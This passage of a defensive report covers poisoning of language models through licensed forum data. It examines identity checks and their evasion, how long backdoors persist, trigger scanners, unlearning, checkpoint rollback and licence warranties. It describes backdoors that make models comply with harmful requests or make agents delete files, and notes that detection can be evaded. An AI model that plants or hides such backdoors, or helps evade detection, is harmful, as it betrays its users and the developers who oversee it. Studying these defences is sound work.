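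The guidance also says that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, and it links to the May 2025 document. That document calls the attacks viable threats and refers to malicious actors who use them, but it describes no real case. The newer statement therefore adds nothing to the thin public evidence of successful attacks.

### What a human check can establish

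Platforms often ask for a phone number to limit fake accounts, but using other people's numbers is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for a text-message verification, over the year to July 2025, of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. We estimated earlier that an attacker would need 45,000 posts for a feed with a one-day delay and moderators who catch everything. At these average prices, verifying a new account for each post would cost about $11,700 with US numbers and $222,000 with Japanese ones. Some verifications would fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller but over 90% with another.

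In March 2026, Reddit began a different kind of check, which asks accounts that behave like bots, for example by posting too fast, to show that a human is behind them. Reddit expects these checks to be rare, and accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The preferred method is a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit concedes that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", in an announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person can also create passkeys for many accounts.

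Reddit's check tests whether a person is using an account, and Reddit doesn't plan to act against people who use AI to write their posts. If an account looks suspicious enough to prompt a check, a user who pasted in a chatbot's answer can pass by unlocking a phone, and so can a marketer who types fake reviews by hand. Reddit's new label for permitted automated accounts may be more useful to developers, since they could easily exclude those accounts if the feed includes the label.

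Stronger checks try to limit each person to one identity. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes how this could work without revealing who the person is. An issuer checks that someone is real and hasn't enrolled before, then gives that person a credential. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and even if the websites and the issuer cooperate, they can't link the pseudonyms. If Reddit allowed three accounts per credential, a campaign with 188 accounts, like the one for the Chinese bicycle brand, would need at least 63 people.

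World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt. Users can take a selfie, submit a government ID or have a device called an orb scan their irises, and each website chooses which of these to require. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, but only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Reddit has named World ID as an example of the kind of service it might use, but Reddit could hardly require it of everyone while so few people have it.

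These checks reduce users' privacy somewhat, even if the website learns nothing. Semafor's *Reddit considers iris scanning orb developed by a Sam Altman startup* points out that existing systems must store personal information somewhere, and that people who lose their phones need another way to recover their accounts, and this recovery method becomes the weak point. World's Face Auth compares faces on the user's own phone. But in a separate draft design for checking returning users, a sealed-off program on a cloud server has access to the raw biometric data, according to *BioBind* (2026). Reddit says it wants any outside service to withhold users' real identities from Reddit and not to learn their Reddit usernames, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. That protects people who post about their health or their employer, but Reddit then can't give developers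 a verified author.

### Paying real people

An attacker can get past even a perfect check by paying people who pass it. This happened to Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019 that made people take tests at the same time so that nobody could take two. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that although the participants were human, many soon belonged to hidden pools. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and at best paid participants to prove periodically that they were unique people.

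Idena paid people for holding an identity, which gave them an unusually strong reason to rent theirs out. But it is easy to hire people for small online jobs. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 paid tasks, nearly all on RentAHuman, a site promoted as a way for AI agents to hire people. Almost a third of the tasks asked for proof of identity. The study doesn't report anyone buying forum posts, but an attacker could advertise for posts from verified people in the same way.

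*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that limits on identities work only to the extent that people can't sell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Regular re-checks make selling a credential less convenient, but someone who rents out an account can still show up for them.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a system based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A trusted issuer would check the wallet and hand out a limited number of anonymous tokens, which the user's browser would spend at websites. The limit per person won't hold until the wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym with the issuer. The design also deliberately lets people give a program access within their own quota. Porcelli acknowledges that the system "says nothing about content", since a person can vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

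Personhood checks therefore mainly make a large campaign more expensive. They would do little against 250 well-placed posts, which a few dozen paid people could write in an afternoon.

### What licensors know and may not share

A developer would probably learn more from a platform's ordinary records than from proof that an account is human. Moderation history looks the most useful, especially if the feed gives the reason for each removal. Without reasons, a developer can't tell malicious posts from honest ones that moderators removed for being off topic or having the wrong kind of title. Edit logs come next, since an attacker can't easily make an edit without leaving a record.

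Account age is the easiest signal to share, but it is also the easiest to buy. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists one shop that sells verified accounts on 11 platforms, including Reddit, for $2.10 to $40 each, and another that sells aged accounts. At the first shop's prices, 188 accounts would cost between about $400 and $7,500. The developer should therefore ask for each account's history as well as its creation date.

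The platform's login records could be even better at linking accounts that belong to one campaign, but they are also the most sensitive. EU data protection law covers account histories and internet addresses that someone could trace to a person, even without a name. A licensor may therefore need a legal basis to share them, and users who accepted a licence for their posts may not have expected it to cover their login habits.

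Licensors also have commercial reasons to withhold detailed removal records. The records would reveal how much spam the platform carries, which could lower the price of the feed, and a leak would help spammers learn what gets them caught. The developer may not want to tell the platform which posts it uses.

A developer could get much of the benefit without seeing the raw records. The platform could compare the logins itself and send only a group number for accounts that seem to belong together. It could also give account ages in broad bands and replace usernames with random labels that stay the same within one customer's feed but differ between customers. The developer could then apply a limit to a whole group of accounts without learning who owns them. Random labels reveal much less than login records would, but the data may still fall under privacy law because the posts themselves may identify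 who wrote them.

The platform should sign these signals and its deletion messages along with the posts. Otherwise an intruder who couldn't alter a post's text could still mark a hostile account as trustworthy or delete accurate answers by sending false removal notices.

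## If poison gets through, can it be found and removed?

A developer can usually remove poison by restoring a copy of the model from before the campaign and retraining it without the hostile posts. This works only if the developer kept records of what went into each version. Waiting for the poison to fade is unreliable. Finding the poison is harder than removing it. Scanners can detect some kinds of backdoor, but researchers have tested them mostly on backdoors they planted themselves through fine-tuning, whereas a backdoor from a poisoned feed is more likely to enter during pretraining.

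### Does poison fade?

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. After Souly and colleagues planted an English-to-German backdoor in Pythia, they trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate started near 100% and declined at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

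In a separate test, a Pythia model received five batches of pure poison near the end of its training, followed by about 1,000 clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, which means that each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points. For example, if success fell from 90% to 80% between the 10th clean step and the 100th, it would reach 70% at the 1,000th and 60% at the 10,000th. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) assumes instead that each clean step removes a fixed proportion of what remains. A backdoor that halved every 1,000 steps would be below 1% after 7,000. A developer could reasonably wait for a backdoor to disappear if it declined this way, but the decline in the Pythia test looks closer to logarithmic.

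Training on clean data also made the Pythia backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. It quickly stopped doing so, but its response to the real trigger faded slowly.

Training settings also affect whether clean data removes a backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes backdoors in models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. After 25 training passes through clean data at either of two low learning rates, the backdoors still worked at least 99% of the time. At a higher rate, they worked between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on a setting that shrinks the model's weights during training. Ordinary post-training is no more dependable. It removed Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors in a small test but left Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor in place.

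### A model updated every month

A model updated monthly may never get a long run of clean data, because each delivery can bring new hostile posts. The posts don't have to arrive close together, since the 250 documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' largest model amounted to only about one per billion tokens. A few dozen posts a month might therefore add up to a backdoor, though nobody seems to have tracked one through a series of monthly updates.

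Research on clean updates suggests that an update could remove a particular planted claim or leave it in place, and that the developer can't predict which. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models further on educational web pages collected after each model's original cutoff date. Five of the six got better at questions about news from before the cutoff, so the updates caused little overall forgetting. But on true-or-false questions about earlier news, each model got 8–13% of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, while getting others right for the first time. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing.

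Öncel and colleagues attribute the good retention mainly to repetition. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new, so the models saw many old pages again. A feed of new posts repeats much less. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulated monthly updates over 114 web crawls and found that models forgot much of the older material unless the training mixed some of it back in, a technique called replay.

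Replay also trains the model again on any poison in the archive. *When to Review* (2026) proposes replaying difficult examples sooner, with difficulty measured by perplexity. A document full of gibberish has very high perplexity, so this rule could replay it more often than ordinary text. A developer that replays old posts should therefore apply moderators' deletions to its archive as well as to the latest delivery.

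### Searching for a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender could recover an unknown trigger from a finished model. They built about 800 backdoored versions of six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, write in a hostile tone, label dangerous prompts as safe, or disparage a famous person. The defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

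Gradient-based searches, which repeatedly adjust a piece of text to make the bad behaviour more likely, never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that can make even an unpoisoned model break its rules.

A cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

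However, the researchers had put the planted trigger among the candidates. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token less than one time in five. A developer could test the whole vocabulary with about 19 million responses, but testing all of the more than 16 billion possible token pairs would take about 2.5 trillion. The method can't exhaustively search for even a two-token trigger, though it might succeed if one of the tokens worked alone.

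Ranking can also fail to single out a planted trigger. On one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label dangerous prompts as safe, so the planted trigger's first place was not evidence that it had been planted. In another combination, so many tokens worked as jailbreaks that the trigger ranked 345th. A second test could rule out most of these false leads. It measures how strongly the input and the weights together control the model's internal signal for the behaviour, and this measure dropped sharply for planted triggers but usually not for jailbreaks.

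*ToxScreen*'s models also differ from a model poisoned through a feed. Their fine-tuning data contained 1%, 5% or, for most models, 10% poison, a far higher share than an attacker would be likely to reach in pretraining through a feed. The number of poisoned examples, which matters more for simple backdoors, was more realistic, at fewer than 1,000 per model. But the models learned the poison in a short final stage, with no clean training afterwards to weaken it, so the search would probably do worse on a backdoor learned early in pretraining.

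*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that belief manipulation has no trigger, so searching for triggers is unsuited to finding it. The disparagement attack in *ToxScreen* is close to belief manipulation, because its only trigger is the name of the person it disparages. In the most successful version for each model, 55–100% of the answers that discussed the person were negative. A developer that correctly guessed who was targeted could find the attack by asking the model a few questions about that person. Otherwise, it would have to test many names, starting with those that had suddenly become common in the feed.

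Ordinary benchmarks are little help in detecting poisoning, as Hu and colleagues found with their agents. In *ToxScreen*, some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points, but a developer would notice this only by comparing the model with a matched clean one.

### Other ways to scan a model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that gets its candidates from the suspect model. It works in three steps:

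1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects responses under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned examples from their training data, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these responses.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. These include unusually predictable output and a tendency to process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

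The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. For backdoors with a fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The clean sample is small, though, so a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies, and recovered a working trigger in most but not all of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it alongside other defences.

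The scanner may work less well on poison from a feed. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor during fine-tuning. A model that saw a few hundred hostile posts among trillions of tokens may not be able to reproduce them. The Pythia test also suggests that later clean training can remove the response to partial triggers.

Even fine-tuned models don't always reproduce the poison they were trained on. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison when they tried the approach on their own backdoored model. They instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set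 of prompts and look for those on which the models still differ.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The suspect and the imitation differed more than 50 times as much on prompts that set off the backdoor as on near misses, measured against the normal variation on harmless prompts. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the wider set included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The researchers argue that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A developer that updates its model monthly could use the previous month's checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as the clean one, but the comparison would not reveal a backdoor that both checkpoints shared.

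Several other results are too preliminary for a developer to rely on:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger by examining the weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.
- Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a scanner that labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same label.
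- Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who writes forum posts can't change the developer's training process, which rules out one way of disguising a backdoor. Someone who releases a malicious model controls its whole training process and can add a penalty for looking different from a clean model. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, they could still plant some backdoors, though others failed or ruined the model.

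### Tracing an answer to its source

Once somebody notices a strange answer, the developer can start by searching the text of the stored training data for the posts that caused it. If an agent tries to download a program from an unfamiliar web address, searching for that address could find the poisoned posts. A slight preference for one brand is harder to trace because thousands of honest posts may also praise that brand.

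The developer could establish the cause directly by retraining the model without each suspect post and comparing the results, but that would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but the exact calculation needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of calculation intractable at its scale and instead retrieves the training passages most similar to an answer. Similarity can help the developer choose which passages to investigate, but it doesn't show that a passage caused the answer.

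In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how well a search can find the training document that supports a model's answer. They further trained nine models on a collection of invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew which article supported each answer. They also added decoys that covered the same topics but left out the crucial facts. Their method scored 52.2% on a measure of how often the right source appeared in the top ten results, compared with 37.3% for the best existing method. That would help an investigator, but the search still often missed the source, even though it had only one collection to cover.

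Another approach is to nudge the model towards and away from a suspicious answer, then see which training examples it becomes better or worse at predicting. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) reports that this outperforms earlier methods, but still describes tracing answers to training data as a fundamental open problem.

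Influence scores are more practical for small fine-tuning sets. In tests on models that summarise documents, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) found 87–89% of the poisoned examples among the 20% with the highest scores. Checking that 20% would mean reading 2,000 examples from a set of 10,000, which staff could do, but 2 million posts from a feed of 10 million.

### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This would avoid retraining, but it often fails to remove the effects of poison even when the developer has identified every hostile post. A model can lose the ability to repeat a post but keep the behaviour it learned from that post. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave unlearning methods exactly the poisoned examples to remove. Across several attacks and model designs, the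 methods often left the bad behaviour in place.

Unlearning can also be temporary. One common method reverses the usual training step so that the model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the results as often superficial because the knowledge can return after harmless fine-tuning on other data. A developer that updates its model every month would have to check for the poison again after each update.

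If the developer knows the trigger, it can study how the model responds. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language when triggered and found internal features whose removal suppressed the switch. Features that only detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, and removing features could also damage the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, one of the few studies of backdoors planted in pretraining, found that the components that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language.

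Removing parts of the model blindly is worse. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, the success rate of one group of backdoors fell from about 21% to 7–10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. In another group, removing 90% of the model made the backdoor stronger and reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing.

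The most promising treatment for an unknown trigger is to plant a second, harmless backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope of removing the first too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tried this on models that had learned to insult users. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on 128 clean examples left three of four backdoors working 80–95% of the time, while the second-backdoor treatment brought all four below 1%. After treatment, the share of ordinary instructions that a Qwen model handled properly fell by 1–6 percentage points.

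*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on agents that could delete files or transfer money. Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. After the researchers also trained the agents to ignore the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Planting the second backdoor sometimes caused the original trigger to set off the second backdoor's action, so the defender should make that action harmless. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger inside a treated model.

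Both studies used backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so the treatment may work differently on a backdoor planted during pretraining. A developer that doesn't know the original trigger also can't test whether the treatment worked.

### Returning to a clean checkpoint

The developer can avoid that uncertainty by rolling back to a checkpoint from before the first hostile post and training from there on cleaned data. A useful checkpoint includes not only the weights but also the optimiser state, the running figures that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training partway through because its developers had also published the optimiser states.

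For each checkpoint, the developer should record the earlier checkpoint it came from, the deliveries used (identified by their signed roots), and the edits and deletions applied by then. The developer should also record the filter versions, the weight given to each source and the order of the data. The records also need to cover later models, including any trained on the poisoned model's answers.

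Suppose a developer updates its model at the end of each month with posts from a home-repair forum. An attacker starts posting on January 10 to plant a backdoor, and an investigator discovers the campaign on May 10. The table assumes that 25 hostile posts reach the January update and 75 reach each later one. The last column uses Souly and colleagues' result that 100 poisoned documents were too few for their backdoor and 250 were enough, and assumes that the effect of earlier posts doesn't fade between updates.

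| Checkpoint | Hostile posts added | Total so far | Likely result of a test with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 | 0 | 0 | No backdoor |
| January 31 | 25 | 25 | Looks clean |
| February 28 | 75 | 100 | Looks clean |
| March 31 | 75 | 175 | Uncertain |
| April 30 | 75 | 250 | Backdoor works |

If the developer relied on the test, it might return to the February checkpoint, which already contains 100 hostile posts. Another 150 that slipped through later could then complete the backdoor. The delivery records show that December's checkpoint is the last clean one, provided the developer has found the campaign's first post. Recovery would go like this:

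1. On May 10, the developer stops using the feed for training, withdraws the April model and puts the December version back into service. It also removes the posts from its search system, which has a separate copy.
2. It traces the campaign back through related accounts, similar wording and late edits. If it found only the posts from March onwards, it would again choose February's checkpoint by mistake.
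3. It removes the hostile posts from the stored deliveries, the replay archive and any crawled copies.
4. It loads the December checkpoint and repeats the four updates with the cleaned data.
5. It repeats post-training and tests the new model with the trigger, if it knows what that is.

The repeated updates may take fairly little compute. Öncel and colleagues got most of the benefit of an update from 6 billion well-chosen tokens. Four updates of that size would total 24 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the roughly 15 trillion originally used to train Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they used. The developer also has to repeat post-training and safety testing, and contracts may determine who pays for all of this work.

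Recovery takes far more retraining if the campaign began before the main pretraining run. Developers usually shuffle a feed into their other data, so hostile posts would be scattered through the whole run. Even an early checkpoint could have been trained on some of them, so the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch.

A developer could reduce this risk by training on older, better-checked text first and adding the recent feed near the end, which leaves a clean checkpoint just before the feed comes in. A backdoor learned late has less time to fade, but it may not be any easier to plant. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and near the end, at the same learning rate, and the backdoor took hold after about four poisoned batches each time.

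## What do data licences promise about the content they deliver?

Publicly available data licences tend to promise that the licensor has the right to provide the content, but not that the content is accurate or free of manipulation. A developer whose model learns a backdoor from a feed may therefore have no claim against the licensor, and even if a claim succeeds, damages may be capped at one year's fees. Promises about what the licensor does, such as how quickly it passes on deletions, are easier to keep and check than promises about the content itself.

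### The large contracts are secret

Google and Reddit have not published their contract, and many other deals lack even a reported price. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, a public timeline, lists no price for Reuters' deal with Meta, Hearst's with OpenAI, or Microsoft's with a group of publishers that includes the Financial Times and USA Today. Outsiders can't tell what these contracts promise about hostile posts.

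Smaller suppliers and lawyers have published documents that suggest where negotiations start. The software company Nuix has a standard dataset licence (2025). Ezel's *AI Training Data License Agreement* is a template, and Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* is a lawyer's memo on what to ask for. WikiRest's *Terms of Service* cover a small commercial interface to Wikipedia that is separate from Wikimedia Enterprise.

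| Document | What the supplier promises | What it disclaims or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuix | Nothing | Title, non-infringement, accuracy, quality, fitness for a purpose, absence of defects |
| Ezel | It has authority to grant the rights; what it discloses about rights and sources is accurate to its knowledge | Model performance |
| Terms.Law | It will cover infringement claims by outsiders | Whether anyone in the data has opted out, beyond what it knows |
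| WikiRest | Advance notice of scheduled maintenance | Accuracy of Wikipedia content, indirect loss, anything above 12 months' fees |

These promises mostly concern legal rights, which makes sense because developers buy licences largely to avoid copyright disputes. A false post about a water heater would break none of the promises. But a company the size of Google can negotiate for much more than a template offers, so the table is weak evidence about the largest deals.

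The Wikimedia Foundation's terms for ordinary users of its sites go further and exclude liability for direct and indirect damages, according to ToS;DR, a website that collects and rates terms of service. That is reasonable for a free encyclopedia, but customers who pay for Wikimedia Enterprise have a separate contract, which may offer them more protection.

### How the clauses work together

A warranty is a promise that a statement about the data is true. If the statement is false, the developer can claim for its own loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover losses from specified claims, usually ones that outsiders bring. If a novelist sues the developer because a forum user posted a chapter of the novelist's book, an infringement indemnity requires the licensor to cover the developer's losses.

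Terms.Law describes the indemnity as "doing the bulk of the work" in a large training-data licence. It gives the developer little protection against poisoned data, because the developer's first loss is likely to be the cost of retraining its own model. Claims by people harmed by a poisoned model are a separate matter.

Other clauses limit what a developer can recover for a broken warranty. An "as is" clause removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the contract. An exclusion of indirect loss rules out compensation for some kinds of damage, typically lost profits, and a liability cap limits the total for the rest. Contracts often lift the cap for certain claims, such as infringement, so a developer should check whether they also lift it for broken promises about content.

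Suppose Reddit's feed carried a backdoor into one of Google's models. If their contract capped liability at 12 months' fees, as WikiRest does, the cap would be $60 million at the reported price. The real contract may have a different cap or none.

Graf and colleagues' nine-hour run on four server nodes (1.3 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens) gives a basis for estimating the cost of retraining. If each node had eight chips, which is usual, that run took 288 chip-hours. The computation grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

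288 × (400 ÷ 1.3) × (15,000 ÷ 52) ≈ 25.6 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $64 million, excluding staff, post-training and safety tests. If Google also loses $30 million in sales while the model is out of service, the total loss is $94 million.

| Contract | Licensor pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| "As is", with no promise about content | $0 | $94 million |
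| Content warranty, no indirect loss, $60 million cap | $60 million | $34 million |
| The same, but retraining counts as indirect loss | About $150 | Almost $94 million |
| Content warranty, no indirect loss, $10 million cap | $10 million | $84 million |

The definition of indirect loss can matter more than the cap. A licensor could argue that its customer's direct loss is only the difference in value between the data promised and the data delivered. If the feed delivers 100 million posts a year, each costs $0.60, so the direct loss from 250 hostile posts would be $150. Courts in different countries might rule differently on this, so the developer should have the contract list retraining as a recoverable loss.

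The $10 million cap corresponds to the reported annual price of Business Insider's articles. A cap based on fees rises with the price of the feed, but about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor through a cheap feed or an expensive one. A cheaper feed therefore leaves the developer with less protection against the same harm.

The caps matter little if the developer has a clean checkpoint. Repeating four monthly updates of 6 billion tokens each would cost about $100,000 in computing on this model, well below either cap. If the poison arrived before the main pretraining run, the caps do limit what the developer can recover, and they cover an even smaller share of the retraining cost for bigger models. A model that took ten times the computation would cost $640 million to retrain, and the $60 million cap would cover about 9% of that.

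Licensors can also require retraining for their own reasons. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* describes the company's data licences as subscriptions and says that partners who lose access must retrain their models without the data. It doesn't mention any contribution from Stack Overflow if hostile posts in the feed force a partner to retrain. A developer that agrees to retrain after losing access has a good argument for asking the licensor to contribute when hostile posts make retraining necessary.

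### What the law might add when a contract is silent

The law fills gaps in contracts with default terms. The *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), from the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, propose default terms for data contracts. The Principles are recommendations to courts and legislators, though parties can also adopt them. Mandatory law and the parties' own agreement take priority over these terms.

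Principle 7 applies when the supplier puts a copy of the data under the recipient's control, as a bulk file does. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier promises that:

- the data matches its descriptions and any samples it provided
- the data suits the recipient's particular purpose, if the supplier knows that purpose and knows that the recipient is relying on its skill in choosing the data
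- the data is of the quality that one would reasonably expect in such a deal, if the supplier is in the business of supplying data of that kind or claims expertise in it

The same promises apply under Principle 8, which covers data that the recipient uses on the supplier's own system.

The commentary in the European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* gives a social network as an example of a supplier that should be responsible for the quality of its data unless the contract excludes that responsibility. By contrast, an online shop that sells its customer list only because somebody asked for it makes no promise about quality by default.

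Even without an exclusion, the promise of normal quality would give little protection against poisoning. The commentary gives the example of a customer list whose buyers would normally expect no more than about 15% of the email addresses to fail. A tolerance of this kind suits ordinary defects, whose harm grows with their share of the data. But 250 hostile posts among 100 million are only 0.00025%, which any realistic tolerance for spam would allow. The developer would have to argue that buyers would reasonably expect a feed to be free of organised attacks, which is much harder to show.

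Samples might help the developer more. According to the commentary, a supplier that provides 100 complete customer records during negotiations promises that the rest will be equally complete. A developer could argue that a licensor that provides a forum sample free of coordinated advertising makes a similar promise about the feed. A careful licensor would state that its sample shows only the format.

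A provider's advertising may not guarantee the quality of its data. Wikimedia Enterprise offers "Data you can Trust" and mentions tools to help detect inaccurate or biased information. Stack Overflow tells prospective partners that its licensed data offers higher accuracy. Such statements can become part of the contract, but offering "tools to help detect" errors doesn't guarantee that the tools will find any. Contracts also often exclude statements made before signing.

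Licensors would prefer Principle 9. It covers real-time access to a device or facility that collects or generates data, and it contains no promise of quality. A forum could argue that its live stream fits, since users generate the posts and the stream only carries them. But the forum also stores and structures the posts and sends the developer a copy, which looks more like the transfer in Principle 7. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute don't discuss forum feeds in these rules, so the question is open.

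Principle 10 is even more favourable to suppliers. It covers a party that only authorises access, plays a passive role and has little influence over the deal. That party makes no promise about quality, and the recipient must indemnify it against foreseeable claims by third parties. A platform that negotiates a $60 million licence and runs its own interface would have difficulty showing that its role is passive.

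The UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) has drafted similar rules. Its *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026) would include authenticity, integrity and accuracy among the criteria for judging data, but again the parties could agree otherwise. The draft's explanatory note defines integrity to include freedom from malicious software that could alter or delete the data, a test that a false post would pass because it is only text.

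Another provision in the February draft, still in square brackets for discussion, would deny the developer a remedy under the default standards if, when it signed, it knew about the defect or could not have been unaware of it. Since every developer knows that forums carry some spam, a licensor could argue that the developer accepted the risk. The developer could reply that it expected ordinary spam, not a campaign to plant a backdoor.

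The draft also exempts "passive" providers from its quality rules. In the February version, a provider counts as passive only if the recipient supplies the means of access and the provider has no control over the data's quantity or quality. A platform with its own API would fail the first condition, even if a court accepted that it can't control what users write.

Later discussions shifted somewhat in licensors' favour. UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (August 2026) suggests asking whether the provider exercises control rather than whether it has control. This could exempt providers that lack the technical means to guarantee quality. Participants at a June meeting also considered a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop an AI model. One suggestion was that the rules might not cover such a deal because the publisher doesn't "provide" data.

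Lawyers disagree about how much the rules should require. The law firm E+H expects them to make it harder for sellers of feeds and training data to describe quality in vague terms (*UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*). ICLRC (2025), a legal research centre, proposed requiring only that data match the agreed description, though the parties could still agree on its completeness, its reliability and how to validate it. The two approaches may give similar protection against poisoned data, because a general standard of quality does little until someone specifies what to check.

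### Should the licensor promise that there is no poison?

Developers have a reasonable case for asking a platform to warrant that its data has not been poisoned, because the platform holds account and moderation records that developers usually lack. Reddit says in a California filing, its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, that it monitors data signals and studies past enforcement to spot changing patterns of abuse. If the platform bore some of the loss from poisoning, it would also have a financial reason to look for poisoning campaigns that don't bother its readers or advertisers.

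No platform can promise what its millions of users will write. A strict warranty against hostile posts would probably be false within hours, and the licensor would be liable for every one it missed. The licensor also doesn't control how much damage a post does, because the developer chooses the filters, how often to repeat the feed in training and whether to wait for moderators to remove posts.

A licensor could try to charge for the risk. If a full retraining cost $64 million and had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual cost would be $640,000, or about 1% of a $60 million fee. But nobody knows the true probability, and the same hostile posts would reach every customer. Five developers could bring claims over one campaign, so the licensor can't rely on fees from unaffected customers to cover the losses.

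The developer would also struggle to enforce the warranty, since it would have to show that the posts came through the feed rather than from a crawl and that they caused the behaviour.

A licensor can more easily accept a promise limited to what it knows. Terms.Law uses this compromise for opt-outs, where the licensor promises only that it knows of none and will make reasonable efforts to honour later ones. A similar clause for poisoning would have the licensor promise that it knows of no hostile campaign in the data it delivers. Government agencies recommend a similar assurance, but a platform can give it truthfully without ever checking its data for poisoning.

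In Ezel's template, the licensor promises that its statement about legal rights is accurate "to its knowledge" after checks that the parties describe in the contract. A similar promise could cover content. For a forum, the contract could require a weekly search for groups of linked accounts that promote the same little-known name. The licensor would break its promise if it skipped the search or hid the result, but not if a careful attacker escaped detection. This seems fairer than a full warranty or an "as is" clause, because each side is responsible for what it can control.

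### Promises that can be measured

The parties can go further and agree on services that either side can check. No well-known public licence for a major forum feed seems to include the full set of such services, though confidential licences may.

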